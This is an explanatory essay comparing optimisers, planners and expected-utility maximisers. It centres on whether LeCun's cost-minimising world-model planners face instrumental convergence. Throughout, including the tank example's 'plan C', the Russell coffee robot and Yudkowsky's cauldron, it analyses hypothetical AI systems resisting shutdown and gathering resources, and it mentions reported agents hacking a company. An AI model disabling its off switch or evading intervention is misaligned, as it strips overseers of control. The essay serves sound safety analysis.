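# Whether optimisers, planners and utility maximisers pose the same risk

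## What is being compared, and why the difference might matter

Some engineers say a machine that only minimises a cost function is not the dangerous maximiser described in the literature on AI risk. Their critics say minimising a cost function is the same as maximising its negative.

The forum post *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs* takes its title from a tweet by LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The post replies that some costs never reach zero, because good outcomes involve trade-offs and limited resources. It argues that when those costs are traced back through causes and effects, a machine that minimises them has the same reasons to gather useful means as one that maximises a utility.

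The disagreement matters for what AI systems people build. LeCun recommends systems that learn how the world works and plan their actions to fulfil an objective. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". If his critics are right, that design carries the danger he expects it to avoid. Neither side has changed its position. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported in October that LeCun was untroubled by a series of incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He blamed leaky containment and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". A critic could fully agree with that remark, since the worry about maximisers is that they do exactly what their stated objective specifies.

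### The vocabulary

Suppose a machine's job is to fill a tank with water. An action is anything the machine can do, such as opening a valve or starting a pump. An outcome is how things stand afterwards, such as a full tank, a half-full tank or a wet floor. The machine's policy is its mapping from situations to actions, for example "when the water is below the mark, open the valve". The mapping is a policy however the machine arrives at it, even if a mechanic built it into the hardware and the machine works nothing out.

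Some machines also contain a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. LeCun (2023), in slides for a talk at MIT, lists it with a cost module, which computes "discomfort", and an actor, which finds the best sequence of actions. A cost function gives each predicted outcome a number, with lower numbers preferred. For the tank, an obvious choice is the number of litres short. A utility function also gives each outcome a number, but higher numbers are better, and an agent that uses one averages them, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The change of sign that the critics have in mind turns a cost of 2, for a shortfall of 2 litres, into a utility of −2, and it keeps the outcomes in the same order from best to worst.

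Actions rarely have certain results, so a planner can compare them by their average results. The expectation of a quantity is its average over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A worn pump that delivers 80 litres on half of all days and 40 litres on the other half has an expectation of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 litres a day, although it never delivers exactly 60. A planner's horizon is how far ahead it predicts and counts results. A tank-filling planner with a one-hour horizon ignores a flood that begins in the second hour, while one with a one-year horizon counts whether the pump will still be running next spring.

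These terms are enough for a first definition of each thing under comparison:

- An optimiser is a system or process that pushes outcomes towards a small, preferred set.
- A planner is a system that predicts the results of possible action sequences and picks one by a stated measure.
- An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action whose utility, averaged over possible outcomes by their probability, is highest.

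The definitions overlap. A machine that predicts the possible results of each plan, scores them, and picks the plan with the highest probability-weighted average score fits all of them. A float valve, the hinged arm that shuts off the water in a cistern when it is full, fits only the definition of an optimiser, because it reliably fills the cistern without predicting or averaging anything. Stricter definitions of an optimiser exclude the valve because they require an internal search.

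### Instrumental convergence

The danger in dispute comes from an argument about the means AI systems would use to pursue their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro (2007) argued that a harmless goal does not make an AI system harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

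Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play once it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off has very low utility by its own measure. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the argument to a conditional, that if the goal is good chess, and being off means no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. In the transcript of his conference presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro adds that it makes no difference whether the system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, so long as it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. If he is right, calling such a system a planner instead of a maximiser does not change the risk, but if he is wrong, some feature of the design does, and it is worth identifying.

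In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal for what it leads to. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The instrumental goals he discusses are self-preservation, the preservation of final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel, and he points out that nobody would say people have a drive to file tax returns, although most people file them.

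Shutdown and resources are the standard cases because in both, a machine can advance its goal directly at people's expense. Shutdown stops the machine from acting, so it sets back almost any goal that lies in the future, but it is also what people use when a machine misbehaves. Resources, which Omohundro lists as space, time, free energy and matter, help with almost any goal, and people depend on the same supply.

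Bostrom's argument for self-preservation covers agents whose goals extend some way into the future and who could help achieve those goals by continuing to exist. He adds that agents without an easy way to gather resources may find that gathering more is not worth the effort. A modest goal does not guarantee that an agent will stop using resources. An expected-utility maximiser with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep checking that it had counted correctly, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

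*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange from around 2019 in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the shutdown argument in its simplest form. Russell described a mathematical model in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the agent a survival instinct or a desire for power. LeCun replied, among other things, that the robot has no further interest in its own survival once it has brought the coffee. That agrees with Bostrom's condition about the future, but the robot still has a reason to prevent its shutdown before it delivers the coffee.

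The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun on the subject, asked why anyone should think that attacking the human was optimal, since a robot that is not all-powerful runs a considerable risk of retaliation. Russell replied that he had only stated what was optimal in the model as he had defined it. Both had a point, because Russell had shown that an ordinary goal can be enough to produce resistance to shutdown, but not how often real situations have the structure of his model. Alex Turner complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that confusion "hangs thick in the air" throughout the exchange. Since the debate, he and other researchers have used mathematical theorems to study when optimal behaviour seeks power.

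A different objection comes from Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of possibilities that its designers gave it to search. No amount of computing power would lead such a program to make plans about its off switch, because acting on the switch is not a chess move. This seems correct for chess programs, but the argument is weaker for a robot whose possible actions include walking over to the switch. The post later discusses algorithms with a wider search space.

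### A machine that fills a tank

This small example, with invented figures, compares different ways of choosing. A machine has to fill a tank to 100 litres, and its penalty is the number of litres short. It has a pump, a reserve from which it can fill the tank by hand, and access to the pump's off switch. Its world model predicts the following results.

| Plan | What the machine does | Litres in the tank | Cost (litres short) |
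|---|---|---|---|
| A | Runs the pump | 100 with probability 0.9; 0 with probability 0.1, because someone switches the pump off | 0 with probability 0.9; 100 with probability 0.1 |
| B | Fills the tank by hand from the reserve | 98 for certain | 2 |
| C | Disables the off switch, then runs the pump | 99 for certain | 1 |

Plan C is the worrying one because the person at the switch may have a good reason to stop the pump, and the table leaves such reasons out. They may have seen a crack in the tank, a cable lying in the water, or a colleague who has climbed in to clean it. In any of these cases an empty tank is the right result. The cost function assigns 100 to an empty tank whether someone stopped the pump to save a life or the motor burnt out. It therefore counts a human decision to intervene as one more fault that can interrupt the pumping, and plan C removes that fault. Plan B also has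 an effect that the cost function omits, since it draws down the reserve, but it leaves the person at the switch able to act.

The table relies on two assumptions about plan C that the objections above call into question. The first is that disabling the switch works every time and brings no reprisal, which is the kind of assumption Zador challenged in Russell's model. The second is that the machine's search, unlike a chess program's, covers actions on the switch. A machine that could not form plan C would have only A and B to consider.

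The case is a simpler variant of one that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used in a talk at Stanford. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a robot has a utility of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Someone then tries to fit a suspend button and finds that the robot has already built other robots to make sure the cauldron gets filled whatever happens to the original. Yudkowsky stresses that the robot has no urge to survive or reproduce. It built the others because they make a full cauldron slightly more likely.

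### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue over whether some machine is a maximiser may be answering different questions. LeCun's tweet was about what engineers design, while Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, so all three could be right.

Identifying a system's mechanism means finding out whether it contains a world model, whether it compares several plans, and how it chooses one. A float valve and a computer-controlled pump may both leave 100 litres in a tank, so the water level alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Success on harder tasks is more informative. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a proof that, on certain tasks with long horizons, a system must keep predictive information to do nearly as well, on average, as the best possible policy. The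 proof treats each prediction as a bet. Two situations may look identical at present even though their histories make an event likely in one and unlikely in the other. A system whose memory has lost the difference must place the same bet in both, so it loses expected reward in at least one.

Nayebi also shows that success on one-step goals does not require a system to know what its actions lead to. His example is a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off by comparing the current temperature with a set point. Even where the proof applies, it shows only that the system retains this knowledge, not that it searches through plans or takes the one with the highest score.

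An observer can predict the float valve's behaviour well by describing it as minimising the number of litres short, even though no part of the valve represents litres, a target or a penalty for missing it. Much of utility theory is about descriptions like this. According to the theorem that Omohundro cites, an agent must behave *as if* it maximises expected utility if it is to avoid losing resources for no benefit, but the theorem doesn't specify the mechanism behind that behaviour. So even if a machine does act like a maximiser, knowing this may tell an engineer little about what is inside it.

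Neither a system's present mechanism nor a good description of its present behaviour settles what it would do if it were far more capable, because greater capability can add new options. Making a float valve from better steel adds none. But a planner with a better world model may discover that the off switch affects the water level, which adds plan C to its options even though its cost function hasn't changed. MIRI's transcript makes the same point about the cauldron. If the robot could only leave the cauldron full or empty, the crude utility function might do little harm, because the result people want would still score highest. The trouble starts when the robot has more options, such as pouring in bucket after bucket until the workshop floods. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to them. A long record of good conduct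 from a machine that has only ever had plans A and B is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if it also had plan C.

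## What makes something an optimiser

The float valve is an optimiser under some definitions and not under others. The definitions also differ on more familiar things, as six cases show: a ball rolling into a valley, a thermostat, gradient descent, evolution, a chess program and a person. Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. It calculates how a small change to each number in the network would affect the error, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

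### Improbable results

One way to recognise an optimiser is by results that chance would rarely produce. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) ranks outcomes from worst to best and considers how probable each would be if nothing were optimising. If *p* is the total probability of all the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, the optimisation power in bits is log₂(1/*p*).

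Suppose ten valves, each open or shut, control the flow of water to a tank. They have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely by chance, and only one fills the tank. A machine that finds that setting achieves a 1-in-1,024 result, which shows 10 bits of optimisation power. If four settings filled the tank equally well, finding one of them would be a 1-in-256 result and would show 8 bits.

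The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the right setting is to have all ten valves open, and each valve is open nine times out of ten anyway. The tank then fills by chance with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the machine's score falls from 10 bits to about 1.5, even though the valves are in the same positions as before. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also measures from a baseline, but treats optimising power as a parameter that can be increased. In its example with four states, a power of zero leaves the original probabilities unchanged, and at a power of 10 only the best state is still becoming more likely as power increases.

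A high score doesn't prove that anything was optimising. Someone who sets the valves by tossing coins will score 10 bits about once in 1,024 attempts, and a reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. Another reader pointed out that a score of 10 bits can even be evidence against an optimiser, if any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100.

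Any sequence of 30 coin tosses could be exactly what some mind wanted, so we also need to decide whose ordering to use. Yudkowsky treats a system as an optimiser only if stating its aim and its power shortens the description of what it will do, and there is no better description that leaves out optimisation. A coin that always lands heads fails this test because "it always lands heads" already describes what it will do. The ball also fails, since gravity accounts for its path. A chess program passes because an observer who can't predict its next move may still predict that it will win.

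Yudkowsky accepts that this makes the test depend on the observer. A powerful enough mind could predict a human brain from its physical parts, without considering the person's aims. This makes the test awkward to use for safety, because whether a machine disables its off switch doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict it.

### Return after a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks instead at how a whole physical system moves. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to reach a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts on the slopes, even if someone knocks it as it rolls. A satellite isn't one, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it stays there.

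This definition doesn't require a separate agent. Flint treats the ball and the valley as one system and doesn't ask which of them does the optimising. He gives the example of a tree, which grows towards its full size even after losing branches and can sprout again from the base if cut down. No one part of the tree optimises the rest. Natural selection may explain how such trees came to exist, but it isn't the process that makes an individual tree grow.

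Flint's example of gradient descent is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x* = 1, and a penalty of (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. The slope of the penalty is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), or −4 at the first guess. With a step size of 0.001 the guess moves to 1.004, and many such steps bring it to 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps start to correct it. Flint suggests that this works for any number, which is a slight overstatement. Overwriting the guess with −1 moves the program into a different basin, and it then finds *minus* the square root of 2, where the penalty is also zero.

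A thermostat, its heater and the room together count as an optimiser, since the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. A team of builders also counts, since they will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. Evolution is harder to classify because its target isn't obvious. One suggestion in the discussion of Flint's essay was that the target is a stable balance among species, since predators that eat all their prey die out too.

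Under Flint's definition, optimisation comes in degrees. Adding a robot that can lift the ball over barriers that would have stopped it lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target without making it any less effective. The ball and valley alone are not retargetable.

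One commenter objected that the definition leaves out programs that find an optimum in a single step. Such a program could derive a formula for a function's slope and solve for the point where the slope is zero, without keeping an intermediate guess that could be disturbed. Flint replied that such solvers are extremely rare in practice. That is a fair defence of the definition's usefulness, but the definition would still leave out some programs that find an optimum.

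### Search inside the system

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan doubts that any definition based on effects can work. *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) considers the idea that a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap meets this definition because a bottle holds far more water with the cap than without it, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

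Filan concedes that the bottle cap isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's full test, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description. Flint's definition also excludes the cap, since a drop that escapes has no tendency to go back in. Filan's other example is his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. He would earn nothing without it, but it isn't optimising his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that the question of which organ does the optimising may have no answer.

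The test also excludes some real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan looks for optimisers that make no difference to the result. Suppose a planning machine fills the tank, but a float valve would fill it to the same level if the machine were missing. By this test, the machine isn't optimising the water level, even if it plans carefully.

Filan wanted a definition that people could check by reading a system's code, because the point of knowing whether something is an optimiser may be to avoid running it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". By this definition,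 the bottle cap's designer was an optimiser but the cap isn't. Similarly, gradient descent searches for the settings of a neural network that classifies images, but the trained network need not search for anything. Whether some trained networks do search internally is an empirical question.

A chess program that searches through possible moves easily meets this definition. The ball clearly doesn't, and neither does a thermostat, which may store a target temperature but doesn't compare alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as selecting organisms for their genetic fitness, but nothing in nature stores fitness as an objective. They present evolution as an analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

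Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks the definition is a promising start but has two objections. First, it relies on the phrase "explicitly represented", and it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If brains represent nothing explicitly, people aren't optimisers, although Hubinger and colleagues use them as a central example. Second, the definition puts gradient descent in the same category as human planning. The square-root program needs only the slope at its current guess. A person can think about next year, notice that their own actions will affect it, and change the plan when circumstances change. Ngo treats abilities like these as matters of degree, and a system can have some of them without the others.

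The second objection matters more for judging danger. A better account of representation might settle whether people count as optimisers, but it wouldn't separate a program that adjusts a number from one that makes plans about the people around it. Hubinger and colleagues are also cautious about their definition. They worry about a system that steers towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

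Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or internal structure can settle whether a system has a goal. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves. Its best possible route there looks the same as random wandering, so its behaviour can't show whether it was trying to get there. Researchers who examine a system's internal structure still have to decide which goal they have found, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This limits what a label like "goal-directed" can establish, but an engineer can still check whether a particular program compares plans.

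### Trying options and taking actions

Some of the disagreement comes from using "optimisation" for two activities, which Demski (2019) separates in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can generate a candidate, evaluate it, discard it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process acts in the world and can take only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly several routes and keep the best. Each correction it makes also affects which corrections it can make later.

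The difference between selection and control affects how to measure optimisation power. In selection, an observer can count the candidates and compare the winner with a random one. A controller produces only one history, so the observer has to imagine the alternatives and decide what would have happened without optimisation.

A control system can work as well as one that searches. A commenter on Demski's essay gave the example of a hot tub at 60°F that should be at 102°F. There is no need to test different patterns of switching the heater on and off, because the best policy is to leave it on until the water is warm enough. Demski's missile could also use a simple model of where its target is, while calculating its corrections by formula. It would then have a world model and an aim but no search, so Hubinger and colleagues' definition would exclude it.

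One of their co-authors replied that a system that searches seems more likely to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar circumstances, where a controller may stop working. He had little confidence in this argument and admitted that "it is ultimately the behaviour that does the damage". He and his co-authors had looked for a good distinction based on behaviour alone but found none.

A chess program does both selection and control. It selects by trying out thousands of moves in its calculations, then exerts control by playing one that it can't take back. The tank-filling machine does the same with plans A, B and C. Considering plan C inside its world model harms nobody, and the person at the switch loses control only when the machine carries it out. People also do both. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) contrasts a chief executive keeping a company on course with a school student who wants to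 become a chief executive. The student is so far from the goal that they first have to choose between plans.

Evolution and gradient descent are harder to classify as selection or control. Demski calls natural selection an obvious case of selection, but a commenter replied that it resembles control because it can't go back, has no final output and works directly on the world. Readers of the 2026 essay *Optimisation* disagreed over whether gradient descent is selection, since it has no pool of competing candidates. The essay itself separates processes that use foresight from those that don't. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the resistant ones survive, whereas a hacker predicts which attack will work. The essay counts tree search as prediction, while Demski counts it as selection.

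Foresight matters for plan C. A process without foresight can favour disabling the switch only after some variant has happened to disable it and done well as a result. A machine that predicts could find the plan before anything like it had happened.

| Case | Improbable result, no better description | Returns after a disturbance | Internal search for a represented objective | Selection or control |
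|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with its heater and room | No | Control |
| Gradient descent | Yes, if its steps are hard to predict | Yes | Yes | Usually selection |
| Evolution | Yes | Depends on the target | Only by analogy | Disputed |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes | Control, with selection inside |
| Person | Yes, to human observers | Yes | Disputed | Both |

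### What an optimiser can lack

Omohundro's argument is that a chess robot would resist shutdown for the sake of its goal. To do this, a machine has to predict that being off would change the result, prefer the result it gets by staying on, and have some way to stay on. A single "yes" in this table does not show that a machine meets all three conditions.

Yudkowsky's measure and Flint's definition require none of this. The observer can supply the ordering of outcomes, and the ball has no model of the valley. Flint does require a system to recover from disturbance, but a system can do that without resisting shutdown. The square-root program corrects an overwritten guess, but it does nothing to prevent the overwriting, and it ends when someone closes it. A thermostat compensates for an open window but does nothing to stop someone unplugging it. To find out whether an optimising system is dangerous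 in this way, an engineer would have to check whether the disturbances it can overcome include human intervention.

Control doesn't require a world model either, although an influential 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby seems to imply otherwise. It holds that anything able to control a system is in some sense a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (2025) objects that a fixed response to each situation, which is all a thermostat has, isn't meaningful evidence of a model. The paper's own theorem shows that agents that pursue goals flexibly enough must have learned to predict how their environment will change.

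A controller without search can still do harm. Demski thinks such a controller might pursue the wrong target powerfully and be severely misaligned, though not by planning to deceive anyone. An optimiser without foresight can also produce something that has foresight, as evolution did with people. So a system with no model and no reason to keep itself running isn't necessarily safe, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't apply to it directly.

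The definition based on internal search comes closest to what the argument requires, because it requires an objective inside the system. But the options being searched don't have to be actions in the world. Gradient descent compares settings of a network, and its objective may be only the error on a fixed set of examples. A chess program looks ahead only through chess moves, so it can meet the strictest of these definitions and still have no incentive to avoid being switched off.

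The robot taxi in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) has both a world model and a preference about the future, because it uses a model of the city to compare routes until it finds one that gets the passenger to the destination in time. It would have a reason to interfere with its off switch only if its model also covered the chance that someone will use the switch, and its options included preventing that. The planners that LeCun recommends are designed to predict the results of their actions, so they resemble the taxi more than the thermostat.

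## How a planner chooses actions by minimising a cost

A planner of this kind repeats one short procedure for as long as it runs. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes it in roughly these steps:

1. The planner estimates the present state of the world from its sensors.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. Its world model predicts the state after the first action, uses that to predict the state after the second, and continues to the horizon.
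4. Its cost function gives each predicted state a number, and the planner adds the numbers up.
5. It tries other sequences in search of a lower total, and keeps the cheapest it finds.
6. It carries out the first action of that sequence, or the first few, and goes back to step 1.

Let *s*₀ be the observed state, *h* the horizon, *C* the cost function and *f* the world model. The planner looks for the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₕ that minimise

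*C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₕ), where each *s*ₜ = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ).

Engineers call this model-predictive control, and LeCun traces it to the 1950s. In his version, by contrast, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

A planner that adds up the costs at every step can choose a different plan from one that scores only the final state. Suppose one plan leaves a tank empty for two hours and fills it in the third, so the shortfalls are 100, 100 and 0 litres. Another plan leaves shortfalls of 40, 10 and 5 litres. The totals are 200 and 55, so the planner that adds up the costs chooses the second plan, although the tank ends up 5 litres short. The planner that scores only the final state chooses the first, because the tank ends up full.

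The planner discards the rest of its sequence after each action because its predictions can be wrong. If the pump delivers less water than expected, the planner observes a lower level than it predicted and makes its next plan from that level. Likewise, if someone stops the pump but leaves the planner running, the planner observes an idle pump and an unfilled tank, and the lowest-cost sequence may now begin by restarting the pump.

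### Searching by sampling

A machine with 10 options at each of 10 steps has 10 billion sequences to choose from, so it can't try them all. If the world model and the cost function are smooth, it can follow the slope of the cost downhill, as the square-root program did. The cross-entropy method, another common approach, needs only a way to score a sequence. It draws sequences at random, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from near those few.

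Suppose the machine is deciding how many minutes to run a pump that delivers 10 litres a minute, and for this example the cost is the number of litres above or below 100. Its first five draws are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 minutes, with costs of 80, 50, 20, 10 and 40. It keeps the best two, 8 and 11, which have a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.5. The next draws cluster around 9.5, and after a few rounds they settle close to 10. For a sequence of actions, the method keeps a separate mean and spread for every number in every action.

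The result is approximate, because the method can settle on a good sequence when a better one lies far from every sequence it sampled. A planner that "minimises" its cost is therefore searching for the lowest cost, which it may not find.

### Two robot planners

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Meta that included LeCun, used this procedure to control a robot arm in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network turns an image into a representation, a grid of about 360,000 numbers that summarises what the image shows. They then trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human remote control. The world model predicts the next representation from the current one and a movement of the arm.

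To set a task, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result. The cost is the distance between the photograph's representation and the one predicted at the horizon, calculated by adding up the absolute differences between their numbers. It covers only the final state, with no separate term for breaking things or for people standing nearby. The researchers did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did so because the model had seen few larger ones.

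With a horizon of one action, the planner ran 10 rounds of the cross-entropy method with 800 draws in each. That makes 8,000 predictions for every movement, and they took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. A planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed 4 minutes per movement with a tenth as many draws. The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, which imitates human demonstrations and doesn't plan. These are average success rates from two laboratories, with 10 trials of each task in each laboratory:

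| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The planner's predictions were far from exact. In one reaching test the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the movement with the lowest predicted cost was about 5 centimetres. The planner compensated for such errors by planning again after every movement, and in the reaching tests the arm finished within 4 centimetres of its goal.

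People did the long-range planning for the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the planner moved from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Assran and colleagues say longer horizons are hard because errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

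*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), the successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, used the same kind of cost and search with a world model of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million for V-JEPA 2-AC. The planner received only a photograph of the final state, and planning several steps ahead took a few seconds on multiple graphics processors. The largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one, and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it. V-JEPA 2-AC had a much higher success rate at picking up and placing, but it was also given photographs of the intermediate steps.

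In a simulated kitchen, Zholus and colleagues also placed a large appliance between the arm and its goal. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters typically left the arm stuck on the wrong side. Larger models, trained to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, learned to go round it. Going round requires movements that don't immediately bring the arm closer to the goal. Plan C for the tank also requires a step that makes no immediate progress, because disabling the off switch puts no water in the tank. A planner that looked only one action ahead would never begin it. The kitchen experiment is a real case of a better world model adding to a planner's options, although it didn't involve off switches.

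### When someone might stop the pump

Both robot planners predict a single result for each sequence of actions, without probabilities. Training a model to reduce its average absolute error moves its predictions towards the median, the middle of the possible results. Plan A has a 10% chance that someone switches the pump off, so its median and most likely result is 100 litres. A planner that scored only this prediction would give plan A a cost of 0 and choose it.

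LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, allows for world models that predict several possible results. His slides say that planning can then use either the average case or the worst case. For the tank, the costs are:

| Plan | Most likely result | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: run the pump | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 100 |
| B: fill by hand | 2 | 2 | 2 |
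| C: disable the switch, then run the pump | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice | A | C | C |

The machine, its options and its cost function are the same in every column. It disables the switch only when its calculation includes the chance of being interrupted. The cost can't fall below zero, but this limit doesn't rule out plan C, because no plan is certain to reach zero.

If the chance of interruption is *p*, plan A has an average cost of 100*p*, so plan C has a lower average cost whenever *p* is above 1 in 100. To choose plan C, the machine must also predict that disabling the switch will reduce that chance. If the 10% risk came from an unreliable motor instead, plan C would carry the same risk. Its average cost would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so the machine would fill the tank by hand.

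A planner that ignores unlikely results is not reliably safe either. Suppose it starts on plan A and then detects an operator walking towards the switch. Once the chance of interruption passes one half, an empty tank becomes the most likely result of continuing, so the planner switches to plan C if there is still time to carry it out. Ignoring unlikely results is also unsafe in general, since a self-driving car that did so would disregard a 10% chance of hitting someone.

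### LeCun's objective-driven AI

The robots have only one cost, the distance to a photograph. The architecture in LeCun's 2022 paper has many, and it combines them as

*C*(*s*) = *u*₁*IC*₁(*s*) + *u*₂*IC*₂(*s*) + … + *v*₁*TC*₁(*s*) + *v*₂*TC*₂(*s*) + …

The *IC* terms make up the intrinsic cost, which the designers build in and the machine can't change. LeCun wants these terms fixed to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He suggests that the intrinsic cost should be high when the battery is low, when a force overloads the robot, or when the robot is wielding a dangerous tool, and low when the robot meets a new situation or perceives joy in people nearby.

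The *TC* terms make up the critic, a trainable part that estimates future intrinsic cost. To train it, the machine retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state. This lets the planner take account of events beyond its horizon. If the tanks had often been empty some time after an operator appeared at the switch, the critic would learn to assign a high cost to states with an operator there. Even a planner with a short horizon could then choose actions that keep operators away.

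The weights *u* and *v* come from the configurator, a module that prepares the other modules for the current task. It can change the weights to make the machine focus on different subgoals at different times.

LeCun favours controlling a machine through its costs because specifying an objective is simpler than programming a complete behaviour, and because the machine can adapt when conditions change unexpectedly. This helps a robot in a cluttered kitchen, but the machine may also adapt to a person reaching for the off switch, since that is an unexpected condition too.

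The Harvard lecture divides the costs into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, including the final one, and at every level when the machine breaks a large plan into smaller ones. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, a high-level plan sets the subgoal of reaching the airport, and a lower-level plan covers getting down to the street and finding a taxi.

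LeCun claims that such a system is safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" because every planned action comes out of a minimisation that includes the guardrails. He contrasts this with large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct only about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he describes some systems that work differently, in which a language model produces many candidates and a separate network chooses the best.

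LeCun is now trying to build his alternative commercially. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he had left Meta to develop world models at a new company, AMI Labs. The company raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), an account of his April talk. He said in the talk that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous". He is right that a machine can't deliberately avoid a harm it doesn't foresee, but foresight also leads the tank machine to choose plan C.

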